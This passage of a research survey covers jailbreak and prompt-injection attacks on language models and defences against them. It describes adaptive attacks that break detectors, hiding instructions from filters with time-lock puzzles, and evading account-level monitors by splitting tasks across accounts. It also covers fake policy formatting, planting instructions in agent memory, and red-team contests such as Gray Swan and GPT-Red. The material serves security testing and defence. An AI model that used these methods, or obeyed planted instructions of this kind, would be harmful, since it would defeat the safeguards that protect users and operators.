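The tests favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. They also let the attacker see each detector's verdict and its confidence score, though a commercial product would normally hide the score. The success rates therefore don't predict how often a customer would succeed in an afternoon. They also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

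A low attack success rate on a small, fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. They recommend testing with both human and automated attackers that know the defence's design and have plenty of computing power. Developers should first try to break their own defence by hand, then publish the code so that others can try. Surviving these tests does not prove that a defence will withstand future attacks.

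Later experiments had similar results. In one, the SecPO researchers' persistent attacker broke a model trained with Meta-SecAlign's method in most test cases. Chen and colleagues, who had tested the Policy Puppetry template, found that filters for reserved markup stopped the plain form of another attack but not a reworded version.

Detectors that read a model's internal activity have the same problem if the attacker can read it too. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) includes an adaptive test of one such detector, HiddenDetect. Its detection rate fell to nearly zero, and 78% of attacks on Llama 2 and 90% of those on Vicuna escaped detection and produced harmful answers. Both are small, old models with public weights, but an outsider attacking a commercial model could not see its internal activity.

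### A proof about filters weaker than the model

These tests can't show whether a better detector would have withstood the attacks. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on prompt filters that are much faster than the model they protect. For any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a way of writing harmful prompts that the model obeys but no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones.

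The condition on speed is realistic, since developers use filters partly because they take little compute. A filter as powerful as the model would take about as much compute to run, and somebody would also have to make sure that the filter was safe.

The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that their maker can create quickly but that take everyone else a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers. In the best-known version, the solution is

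s = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret primes, p and q; r is a random number; t sets the difficulty; and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, a solver has to start with r and repeat the same step t times in a row, squaring the number and taking the remainder mod n. The puzzle's maker knows the primes, so they can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

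With p = 5, q = 7, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times. The maker reduces the exponent from 1,024 to 16 and squares four times. Both get the answer 16. Real puzzles use very large primes, and raising t adds a lot of work for the solver but very little for the maker.

Ball and colleagues use this difference to hide an instruction from the filter:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution as the key. Until someone solves the puzzle, the whole package looks like random bits.
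2. A language model makes random choices between words when it writes an ordinary prompt. The attacker uses the package as the source of those choices, so the result reads like any other innocent prompt.
3. The target recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and obeys it.
4. The filter has to give its verdict before it could have solved the puzzle. If it could recognise these prompts anyway, it would have broken the puzzle faster than the assumption allows.

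Two further theorems cover filters that can run for much longer (any polynomial time). These theorems need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one. Another theorem, on filters for answers, shows that there is a model and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can recognise the harmful answers, even if it runs for longer than the model.

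### What the proofs leave possible

In their main theorem, Ball and colleagues prove that some model has this weakness, but they concede that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. It has to decode its prompts and solve puzzles before answering, which ordinary chatbots are not built to do. They still conclude that filtering without access to a model's internals is impossible in principle. That is a fair claim about guarantees for every possible model, but it doesn't establish that any particular commercial filter will fail.

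They respond to the objection that their result is contrived by pointing out that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. In 2016, an attacker used a flaw once considered a curiosity to steal more than 60 million dollars from a program on the Ethereum network. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) has since built on the theorem to attack commercial prompt guards.

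The proof is barely relevant to the fake refund settings, which contain no hidden content. They are hard to detect because the text alone doesn't show who wrote it.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any finite text, a filter on its outputs can block everything forbidden and nothing else only when some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a rule against programs that would ever perform a harmful action. An algorithm for that rule would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do, so any filter for the rule makes infinitely many mistakes.

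Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate, so infinitely many mistakes can still be rare in practice. The theorem also doesn't apply to outputs of limited length, for which a perfect filter always exists in principle, though finding it may be impractical. A monitor that sees every action before it happens can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions. A check on refunds above 20 dollars is a monitor of this kind, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt it.

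*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that software that rewrites prompts before the model reads them cannot do all three of these things at once: leave every safe prompt unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites, and make every output safe. If a safe prompt is changed into an unsafe one by tiny steps, it reaches a boundary between the two. Because the software leaves safe prompts unchanged and its rewrites change only gradually, it must also leave a prompt exactly on that boundary unchanged. The theorem does not cover detectors that reject prompts outright or filters on answers, so it has little bearing on most of the detectors in use.

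### Attackers with limited skill, time and queries

None of these theorems measures how much work an attack takes, and defenders can reasonably argue that a detector is useful if it makes attacks take more work. Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping detectors as one part of a defence because they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, broke every system it tested, but its results suggest that some systems have become harder to jailbreak. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time the institute needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. UKTN (2025) reported the same trend as a roughly 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests.

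In February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that got past both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The institute's experts, who are far more skilled than most attackers, took months to develop it. A researcher at a leading company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help.

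The attack needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and says that ordinary accounts would probably have been banned for repeated flags. If a provider closed each account after 100 flagged messages, and half of the 660,000 queries were flagged, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. A detector that fails against unlimited attempts can therefore still protect a product if the provider acts on its flags.

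Detection also helps developers fix vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. An attacker who has spent weeks developing one may then have to start again.

### Monitoring across many accounts

Attackers can respond to bans by opening more accounts, so the AI Security Institute advises providers to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) similarly describes developers combining safeguards in training and deployment with monitoring afterwards.

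In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar conversations from different accounts. When a group accumulates enough weak signs of misuse, a language model reads its most suspicious conversations together. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught cyberattacks split across accounts about 30% earlier than a standard monitor did, and it added almost no delay to about 99% of traffic. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attack on several accounts. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The simulations had at most about 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a real provider would probably have many more.

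In November 2026, a team that included some of the institute's researchers tested this kind of monitor against adaptive attacks. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, measured the share of 35 harmful requests that each attack got past the defence:

| Attack | Each message judged alone | Similar messages grouped | Grouped, attack adapted to the grouping |
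|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% | 97% to 100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% |

The monitor would have looked nearly unbeatable in a test that stopped at the third column. Grouping also raised the share of harmless messages blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%. An attacker could deliberately increase that share further. Sending 250 messages, or 0.1% of all traffic, raised it by another 5.2 percentage points.

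The monitor had no account data, however, so the experiment did not test bans. The adapted attacks could also use up to 250,000 queries per request. Sabolić and colleagues built the defence from general-purpose models, and a provider's own classifiers might do better.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, proved that monitoring depends on linking accounts, at least for attacks that split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. If ordinary users return under familiar accounts and attackers use new ones, a provider can restrict new accounts with little effect on ordinary users. If both groups use new accounts and make the same requests, every increase in protection also blocks honest users.

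Retries make an attack that is split across several requests more likely to succeed. If a task has m parts and the provider allows each request with probability a, independently of the others, an attacker with R attempts per part succeeds with probability [1 − (1 − a)^R]^m. With four parts and a at 50%, the attacker's chance of success is 6% with one attempt per part, 88% with five and over 99% with ten. Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies in experiments on 91 programming tasks. None stopped the attacks while keeping false blocks within the study's limits of 1% for similar requests and 0.5% for unrelated ones. Their suggested remedies include reliable links between accounts and a cost for each new identity.

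A shop already requires an order for a refund, so a customer who opens new accounts to keep testing fake settings has to keep buying things, and the shop can count failed attempts against each order. This works less well for settings planted in a product review, because the assistant reads them during other customers' conversations. The shop also can't count attempts made elsewhere. Several of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke are public, so an attacker could run a copy on their own computer, revise the message, and send the shop only the version that works.

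## Automated campaigns against deployed models and applications

Outsiders who test a commercial model can usually only send it messages and read the replies. In 2026, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) ran a large automated campaign of this kind against two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The results were published on June 15 in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026). AI4I (2026) described the report as one of the first independent European assessments of how well leading models withstand automated jailbreaks. The institute later added Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, and judged all the results again under a stricter rule.

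### Four families of attack

The campaign used 7,826 harmful requests, which the institute calls intents, in ten categories such as privacy, cybersecurity and child safety. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the adaptive and persuasive attacks, and the institute's own tool, HackAgent, managed the runs. There were four families of attack:

- **Tree search** is TAP with a small budget. It ran for up to three rounds, wrote three variations of each prompt and kept the best four. If it otherwise worked like the original, it could send at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 messages per intent, compared with 340 in the original experiments.
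- **Iterative refinement** is PAIR, which rewrites a prompt after each refusal.
- **One-shot persuasion** rewrites the request once, using a technique such as an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback from the target.
- **Static templates** apply six fixed transformations, including encodings and role-play.

A scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks. Five judge models then rated each flagged reply, and the institute counted a jailbreak only if at least four rated the reply harmful. The panel could remove false successes but could not recover real ones that the scoring model had missed, so the institute describes its rates as lower bounds.

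The June report had used three judges and required two votes. One of those judges approved 99% to 100% of the attempts it scored, so in practice an attempt needed only one more vote. Under the stricter rule, the success rate of the same tree searches fell from 11.51% to 8.52% on Opus 4.8 and from 6.10% to 5.02% on Fable 5.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
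| Iterative refinement (partial runs) | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The rates for tree search and persuasion are shares of intents, because each intent got one search or one persuasive message. The rate for static templates is a share of attempts, with six attempts per intent. Even if every successful attempt had been on a different intent, templates would have succeeded on only 1.0% of intents on Opus 4.8.

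None of the six templates imitates a policy file, so the campaign did not test structured-policy exploits directly. The persuasion results also don't separate appeals to authority from other techniques. But the near-total failure of well-known templates suggests that an attacker would have trouble reusing any older published prompt unchanged on these models.

Many of the successful attacks would have worked even with a limit on retries. Slightly more than half of the successful tree searches on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 succeeded in the first of three rounds. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive message worked nearly as often as an entire search.

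### Answered and unanswered prompts

Tree search succeeded considerably less often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, mostly because Fable 5 returned more empty responses, which no judge can score as harmful. The overall success rate is therefore the share of attempts that got a reply multiplied by the share of those replies that were harmful.

| Tree search | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
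|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got a reply | 84% | 52% | 72% |
| Success among attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success among all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Out of 100 searches against Fable 5, about 48 got no reply and 5 got a harmful reply. Those 5 are 5% of all searches but nearly 10% of the roughly 52 that got a reply. Opus 4.8 had a similar rate of harmful replies among the searches it replied to, but it replied more often, so it produced more jailbreaks overall.

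Counting only attempts that got a reply hardly changes the results for persuasion, which succeeded 3.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1. The institute concludes that the models differ mainly in their resistance to persuasion, and that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes largely from declining to engage.

That conclusion needs some care because each model's rate covers a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 left the most dangerous requests unanswered, the ones it did answer were easier to handle safely. An empty response also protects people as well as a written refusal does. For a company choosing between these models, the rate among all attempts is a better guide to how often such an attack would succeed. The rate among replies is more useful for predicting what might happen if Anthropic made Fable 5 more willing to answer.

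### Weak points that moved between versions

Success rates also varied widely by subject. With tree search and persuasion attacks combined, 9.24% of attacks on cybersecurity intents succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. For exploit development, a subcategory, the rate was 21.9% against Opus 4.8 and zero against both Fable models. But Fable 5.1 had the highest rate of any model in any subcategory, 45.6% for psychological manipulation.

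Anthropic's own assessments fit this pattern. In its Fable 5 system card, Anthropic wrote that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible, and that some areas of child safety had room for improvement. Tree search succeeded on 10.2% of child-safety intents against Fable 5, the highest rate among the ten categories. Against Fable 5.1, this rate fell to 5.5%, while success rates rose in most other categories. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 and its sister model Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released, so a lack of skill does not explain Fable 5.1's low attack success rate on cybersecurity intents.

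### How much the comparison can bear

The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is seriously flawed because the institute changed the attacker. It used a version of Qwen3-32B against the first two models and a version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B against Fable 5.1. A better attacker would have made Fable 5.1 look weaker than it was. The tree search against Fable 5.1 also used the attacker as its own first scorer, unlike the other runs.

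The institute gives three reasons to think that the new attacker does not explain the whole change. First, the two attackers are similar in size and origin. Second, Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child safety, which a stronger attacker would not cause. Third, a stronger attacker should help every family of attack about equally, but persuasion became 18 times as successful, while tree search changed little among attempts that got a reply.

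The last argument is the weakest because a persuasive message gets only one chance, so its success may depend more on the attacker's writing than the success of a search with many chances does. The institute says at one point that the tree-search gap disappears among answered attempts, but its own figures are 9.7% and 12.1%. It defends the direction of the change between the Fable models but not its size. The institute has not run the new attacker against Fable 5, which would settle much of this.

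*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, describes the general problem that a change in the evaluation procedure can look like a change in the model if testers don't keep the entire procedure the same.

The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on the voting rule. Over tree search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 had a higher success rate than Fable 5.1 when one vote was enough (10.4% vs. 9.9%), but a lower rate when four votes were required (5.8% vs. 8.2%) or all five (1.4% vs. 4.1%). Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule. No one has checked a large sample of the verdicts by hand.

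The iterative refinement results provide little basis for comparison because neither campaign was complete. The run against Opus 4.8 covered 38 of the 55 subcategories, and a software fault stopped the run against Fable 5 after 27. The institute also built HackAgent, so it has an interest in showing that the tool finds failures, but the tool is open source, so other researchers can repeat the work.

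Franco warns that with millions of conversations a day, success rates like these would lead to harmful answers continually. But the rates apply only to harmful requests that use an attack, and the campaign did not measure how common such requests are.

### Safeguards outside the tested model

The institute sent its messages through a hosted gateway and did not model the system prompts, output filters and monitoring of finished products, which can affect safety. According to Anthropic, changes to the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat application, largely resolved Fable 5's child safety problems. Anthropic also found that the later model Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt than when accessed directly without a system prompt. The invented shop would have direct access, so it would have to write its own instructions.

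Anthropic also changed Fable 5's safeguards after the June report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on July 1 that Fable 5 had returned with a new classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts using the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls on the model. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers target dangerous cybersecurity uses. Since few cybersecurity attacks had succeeded in the Italian campaign, the new classifier may not have changed the overall rates much.

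Anthropic has since replaced all three models. It released Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, which has sections on prompt injection and on tests by the AI Security Institute. No outside campaign like the Italian one appears to have covered Fable 5.2 yet. The Fable 5.1 results are a poor guide to it, because the weak points changed so much between the previous two versions.

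### Scanners that separate attacks from scoring

A company can test its own application with a vulnerability scanner, a program that sends many attacks and reports how many worked. Open-source examples include garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo. Both garak and PyRIT have one part that sends attack prompts and records the replies, and another that decides which replies count as failures (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026, *When Scanners Lie*).

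NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* divides the work further:

1. A generator connects garak to the model under test. Despite its name, it does not generate the attacks.
2. A probe supplies the attack prompts for one type of weakness.
3. A scorer checks the replies for one type of failure. (NVIDIA calls this part a detector, but it only grades replies after the fact and blocks nothing.)
4. A harness runs each probe with the scorers recommended for it, and an evaluator reports the results.

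By default, garak collects ten replies to each prompt and reports its failure rate as the share of replies that failed. In *Red team your AI model with garak*, Aracan (2026) recommends the tool to teams that have built an internal chatbot and want to run a first test on hardware they already own.

The invented shop could write a probe that sends fake refund settings and a scorer that flags replies that promise more than 20 dollars. If the scorer missed some promises, the shop could correct it and regrade the saved replies without repeating the attack. It could also replace the scorer with one that checks the payment records in a test system.

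Separating attacks from scorers makes it easy to pair a good attack with a bad scorer. Of garak's built-in scorers, 82% use rules such as keyword matching. Erez and colleagues rescored the same replies with a language model, and the results differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories. Anyone comparing two scans should therefore check that both used the same scorers.

Microsoft's PyRIT leaves more of the design to the tester than garak does. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) compares garak's regularly updated library of attacks with PyRIT's custom scenarios, which follow the tester's instructions and can run over one step or several.

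### Promptfoo's test of official-looking formatting

Promptfoo generates tests in two steps. A plugin supplies requests for one type of failure, such as revealing personal data. A strategy then changes how each request is delivered. Testers choose plugins and strategies separately, so they can apply one strategy to many kinds of request. They then grade the replies.

One of the strategies, described in Promptfoo's *Authoritative Markup Injection Strategy*, comes close to testing structured-policy exploits. It generates official-looking structure around an existing request, without changing the request itself, and tests whether the target becomes more likely to comply. The structure may resemble technical documentation or a formal compliance requirement.

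To measure the effect of the formatting, the tester also has to send the plain requests. Suppose the shop tries each of 50 improper refund requests both ways, and the assistant grants 2 in plain form and 9 with official-looking formatting. The formatting has raised the success rate from 4% to 18%. If the tester had sent only the formatted requests, they would have seen the 18% but not known how much of it came from the formatting.

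Even this comparison would leave some doubt, because the model that writes the formatting may also add persuasive wording. A third version with the same added wording but no special layout would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the layout. Repeating each request would also help.

Promptfoo attributes the weakness to training on large amounts of structured text and says that attackers increasingly use professional-looking formatting. Its page documents how the test works but gives no success rates for the strategy and no data on attackers.

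The strategy's standard example is a request that is harmful in any format, so a target could pass the test by recognising the harmful content and still obey fake refund settings. To test for that, the shop would have to supply its own requests.

### An OpenClaw agent at three levels of hardening

Roy Belio used garak in May 2026 to test the controls around an agent, in an article for Red Hat Developer. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model tools for running commands and working with files. Belio wrote 15 probes in six categories and sent 91 prompts to the agent at each of three levels of hardening:

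- At the first level, the agent had full access to its tools and no added controls. Its tools ran in the same place as 22 sensitive settings, including passwords and access keys.
- At the second, a separate container with none of those secrets ran the tools, and a network policy restricted its connections.
- At the third, a classifier also screened inputs for prompt injection before the model read them.

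Models with ordinary safety training refused too often to be useful in this test. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every attack, so the controls behind them had nothing to stop. Belio instead used a version of Qwen3.5-35B with its refusals removed, which complied with every prompt. This is a sensible way to study what happens after a model has been fooled, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary model would be fooled.

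| Attack | No controls | Separate container and network policy | With classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords and keys | 50–67% | 0% | 0% |
| Taking control of the wider computer cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded instructions | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Escaping the container | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Misusing tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Planting instructions in memory | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

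The separate container stopped the theft of passwords and keys because it didn't contain any. The network policy stopped attacks on the wider cluster by blocking the connection they needed. Like the gate in *NOMOS*, neither control depends on the model recognising a forgery.

The network policy initially had a gap: it let the container look up internet addresses through any outside server, and Belio sent out a file's contents through those lookups. The obvious correction failed because the system translated addresses before applying the rule, but a rule that identified the permitted servers by label worked. A scan using only standard prompts could easily have missed the gap.

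Most of the improvement against encoded instructions came before Belio added the classifier, although Red Hat Developer credits the classifier with stopping them. Their success rate had already fallen from 56% to 11% with the container and network policy. Container-escape prompts still succeeded 38% of the time at the second level, yet all eight methods Belio tried for gaining higher privileges inside the container failed, so the garak scorer may have counted something short of a real escape.

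The samples were very small, with 91 prompts across 15 probes, or about six per probe. One of the two memory probes succeeded 67%, 17% and 33% of the time at the three levels, which would fit four, one and two successes out of six. The classifier is unlikely to have made that attack easier, so the rise at the last level is probably chance. Zero successes out of six would also be compatible with a true success rate as high as 39%. The zeros for password theft are more reliable than that, because there is a clear reason the attack can't work.

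The classifier was apparently the ProtectAI model that raised many false alarms in Liu's comparison. Belio's test contained only attacks, so it did not measure false alarms. The classifier also let through plainly worded requests for harmful actions, because it detects attempts to override instructions and has no information about what the user is allowed to do.

### Instructions planted in an agent's memory

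None of the controls reliably stopped attacks that planted instructions in the agent's memory or configuration files. The agent has to write to these files as part of its normal work, and it can do so without a network connection or a password. A malicious request to remember something for next time can be worded almost the same way as a legitimate one.

This attack can turn an imitation policy into one the agent has good reason to follow. If a customer got the shop's assistant to save the fake refund settings in its own configuration file, then in later conversations the assistant would find them where it normally finds real instructions. Checking a message's source would not help then, because the text would come from a trusted file.

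Attackers have tried this outside tests. Red Hat Developer cites a February 2026 report from Microsoft's security team about attackers who used specially written links to plant lasting recommendations in AI systems' memories. It also cites A-MemGuard, a defence that compares the conclusions an agent reaches from several related memories and looks for an outlier. In its developers' tests, A-MemGuard cut attack success from 100% to 2%. Detectors that judged each memory alone missed 66% of the poisoned ones. Belio did not test A-MemGuard. A simpler defence for the shop would be to prevent the assistant from writing to its configuration.

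### Customer-service agents in use

There is little public evidence on automated attacks against live customer-service agents. GPT-Red's attack on the vending-machine agent Vendy comes close to the shop's situation, but OpenAI had a detailed simulation to practise on. An outsider who ran hundreds of refund attacks against a real shop could take its money, and a shop that tests its own assistant has little reason to publish the failures.

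Developers can avoid risking real money by attacking a copy with the same instructions, tools and filters but simulated payments. The copy should also include the shop's account limits and fraud checks. Without them, a scan could count a refund as a successful attack even though the live payment system would have stopped it.

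## Comparisons of automated and human testers

Suppose the invented shop pays a security consultant to attack its assistant for a day, then runs a search agent against it overnight. The consultant sends 60 messages and breaks 3 of the shop's 10 rules. The agent sends 6,000 messages and breaks 6. The agent breaks more rules, but it makes a hundred times as many attempts and might have broken fewer than the consultant if it had stopped at 60.

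A fair comparison gives both testers the same targets, goals, judge and access, including the same view of the target's instructions and replies. It also needs a common limit on effort, which is harder to choose. Because an agent can send thousands of messages quickly and cheaply, allowing both testers the same number of attempts removes its main advantage, while allowing them the same number of hours favours it. An organisation choosing between them would probably do best to compare what each finds for the same money. No published comparison of people and agents appears to hold all of these factors equal.

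### The prompt injection contest of late 2025

Gray Swan ran the three-week public competition that OpenAI later copied to test GPT-Red. The AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

Each of the 41 scenarios stopped an agent partway through a task and let the attacker fill in one piece of outside material, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement. The attacker could read the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took that action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts,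 but only 8.5% of attempts met both conditions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate of the 13 models and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Saved attacks that succeeded when replayed | 2.5% | 45% |

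Attacks succeeded in 1.0% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but contestants still broke it in more than a third of the scenarios, not counting four from a preliminary round. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts on every model, so the contestants had not run out of working attacks when the contest ended.

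### Attacks that worked on other models

The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment in which Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

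Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Much of the transfer between models may have a simpler explanation, since any attack that gets past a strong defence is likely to get past a weak one. Contestants also adapted attacks from one model to the next, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Success was also partly luck, since attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked again at least half the time, but not always, when replayed against the same model.

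Some of the attacks that worked most widely were structured-policy exploits. One contestant wrote 11 similar attacks as formal documents that claimed to replace the agent's rules, and these worked in 8 scenarios and on 5 models. Another contestant's 63 attacks, which presented the task as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. A contest's results can therefore depend heavily on whether a few particular people enter.

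### GPT-Red against the contestants

OpenAI built its own copy of the contest, removed the human attacks and had AI attackers write new ones against GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did considerably better when it could test drafts on the target and revise them. GPT-Red, which had trained by self-play, did best. OpenAI's announcement reports that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red also succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, and it tended to make more queries.

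The GPT-5.5 result may matter more to other developers, who can't use GPT-Red. It suggests that an ordinary model with a way to test its attacks can already find more than the contestants did, at least when someone else has set up the scenario.

The comparison used the same target model and goals, but effort and access differed. Contestants divided their attempts among 13 models whose names Gray Swan had hidden. GPT-5.1 was included only in the second main round and received the fewest attempts of any model, while GPT-Red could concentrate on it. GPT-Red's query tool can also return verdicts from judge models, whereas contestants saw the agent's response and had to request a verdict. The contest ran GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off, so a copy with reasoning on would have been a somewhat different target.

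The figure of 13% for people is also hard to reconcile with the contest's results. Dziemian and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 had the smallest share of scenarios with at least one successful attack, at 35%, so the share for GPT-5.1 must have been at least that high. OpenAI may have used different scenarios. It may also have averaged the success of individual human attacks, which would fit Wallace and colleagues' description of the results as average success rates. If so, the comparison is between GPT-Red's best attack after many drafts and a typical human attack, and GPT-Red's lead over all the contestants together would be smaller than the two percentages suggest.

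The result does show that the contest's success rates were not a ceiling, since a more persistent attacker found far more successful injections in similar scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues had called the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, because contestants knew more than a real attacker would.

GPT-Red's most original attack, which imitates a model's own reasoning, looks less original when compared with the contest entries. Contestants used the same general idea in thousands of entries, and it had the highest success rate, 4.3%, of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. GPT-Red may well have discovered it independently.

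Wallace and colleagues add that their result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it never tries.

### What people still add

In these tests, people also decided what to attack. Gray Swan, the AI Security Institute and the companies designed the contest's scenarios, which included harms that a generic list would probably leave out. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses the deadline. OpenAI's researchers chose the three goals for the attack on the office vending machine.

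Systems such as POLARIS can generate goals from a written policy, but they miss what the policy omits. People from other places and professions may notice those omissions. Microsoft began recruiting universities, researchers and regional experts for this kind of work in July (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*).

NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* summarises a study based on interviews with dozens of people who attack language models, including security professionals, academics, hobbyists and artists. The researchers sorted the interviewees' methods into 35 techniques and 12 strategies. The interviewees looked for new failures and had little interest in repeating old ones or measuring how often failures occurred, since one example is enough to show that a failure is possible. They worked partly by intuition. They might back off or start a new conversation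 when a model seemed close to refusing, and they kept varying the request when it seemed close to complying.

The study concludes that red-teaming is a manual activity, and that automated parts are often most useful for giving people ideas. But it describes how people worked when the practice was new and does not test them against machines. Current agents also change their approach after a refusal, so this persistence no longer distinguishes people from machines. The focus on novelty is a better argument for human testers, because the agents in *Claudini* and AgenticRed often recombined published ideas.

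People also judge how serious a failure is. NVIDIA notes that red-teamers often worry more about a harm that appears after one short message than about one that takes lengthy manipulation to produce. Other judgements require knowledge of the subject or the product. In June, a researcher published apparent jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that a different model had written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic was defending its own product, so its claims need independent checking. Still, a judge model given only the text could not have determined which model wrote it.

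### Hours of expert work

Government testers often report how long they needed to find a universal jailbreak. The AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks.

The hours reported for human testers are those of skilled people who also use automated tools. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's team using its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused a request. The testers may also have access that outsiders lack, so an outsider with the same skill would probably need longer. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its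 monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately.

The time also depends on the subject. Davies reported about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the institute's figure of a 40-fold increase in effort comes from comparing two models released six months apart and likewise covers only certain kinds of request.

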